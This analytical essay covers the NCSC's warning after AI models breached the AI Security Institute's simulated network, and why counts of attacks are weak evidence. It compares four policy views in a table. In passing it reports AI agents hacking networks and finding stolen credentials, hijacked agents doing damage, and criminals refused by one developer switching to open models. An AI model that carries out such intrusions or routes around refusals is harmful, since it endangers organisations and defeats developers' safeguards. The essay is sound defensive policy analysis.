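On 1 December, the NCSC responded to the Astra models' success on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's simulated network, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic security standards. The agency expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027 and considers any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

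The NCSC asked organisations to take systems off the internet where they can and to patch the rest within hours instead of days. This advice is meant to raise the share of flaws that defenders fix in time. It is much harder for a hospital to follow than for a software company.

The agency avoided claiming that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that Zero Energy had none of the patches released from September 2026 onwards, so the test cannot show how well the autumn's patches would have protected it. The falling cost of attacks may matter more. A typical successful attack cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, more than twice as much as with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later.

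In September, the NCSC's Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use autonomous agents as freely as attackers can. In its annual report in November, the agency expected the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, because they control their own networks and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be right if attackers gain first and defenders later, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The NCSC also warns that defenders will keep their advantage only with investment and clear direction.

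### Why attack counts are weak evidence

Counts of attacks lag behind the attacks. Victims may take months to notice a break-in and longer to report it, and some never report it. CISA's list records when the agency added a flaw, which may be long after attackers first used it. A low count for September may therefore mean that attackers were slow to adopt AI, or that victims had not yet noticed the attacks.

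It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. A login with a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or an agent typed it. The NCSC says that current attack software is noisy and therefore easy to detect, so its reports probably over-represent careless attackers. If future software is quieter, the recorded number of AI attacks could fall while the actual number rises. The recorded number could also rise because more investigators are looking for signs of AI.

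Another problem with CISA's list is that it counts flaws rather than victims. Many websites run on PHP, so one of the critical PHP flaws that researchers disclosed in October could expose far more people than a dozen flaws in obscure products, yet it would add only one to the count. We can also tell little from the disclosure about who gained, because that depends on whether website operators installed the fixes before attackers could use the flaws. The list also leaves out attacks that use stolen passwords or forgotten access keys, which need no software flaw. The NCSC's recent cases suggest that agents are good at finding such passwords and keys.

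Successful defence leaves even less of a record. If a maintainer repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no attack to record, and nobody can be certain that one would have happened.

### What would support each view

Better evidence would come from comparing similar organisations or products that differ in one respect, such as whether their maintainers had early access to a model. Each of the four views predicts something researchers could look for.

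| View | Observation in its favour | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Serious attacks increase after models cross a threshold, and safeguards on those models reduce them | Most harm comes from models well below any threshold |
| Defenders first | Software whose maintainers had early access has fewer successful attacks once attackers catch up | Early access makes no difference because users don't install the repairs |
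| Least privilege | Hijacked or mistaken agents do less damage where their permissions are narrow | Most harm comes from attackers' own agents, which no customer's permissions restrict |
| Wide release | Small organisations with good agents patch faster, and attacks do not increase after a release | Attacks increase soon after a developer publishes a model's weights |

The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks fits some of these predictions better than others. The attackers needed no unusual abilities, which makes capability thresholds look less relevant to everyday crime, though these thresholds exist mainly to prevent rarer and much larger disasters. Their use of open models supports the claim that criminals refused by one developer can go elsewhere, and suggests that publishing models does some harm. The trade in illegal access shows that attackers can sometimes get around identity checks.

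None of this measures the effect of a single agent feature, but the coding agent's developer can collect better evidence from its own customers. With their consent, it could offer overnight runs to a random half of those who ask and record how many flaws the agent finds for each group and how long customers take to install the repairs. If the customers with overnight runs find twice as many flaws but install no more repairs, the feature has mostly lengthened their list of known weaknesses. The developer should help them test and install fixes before it expands the search.
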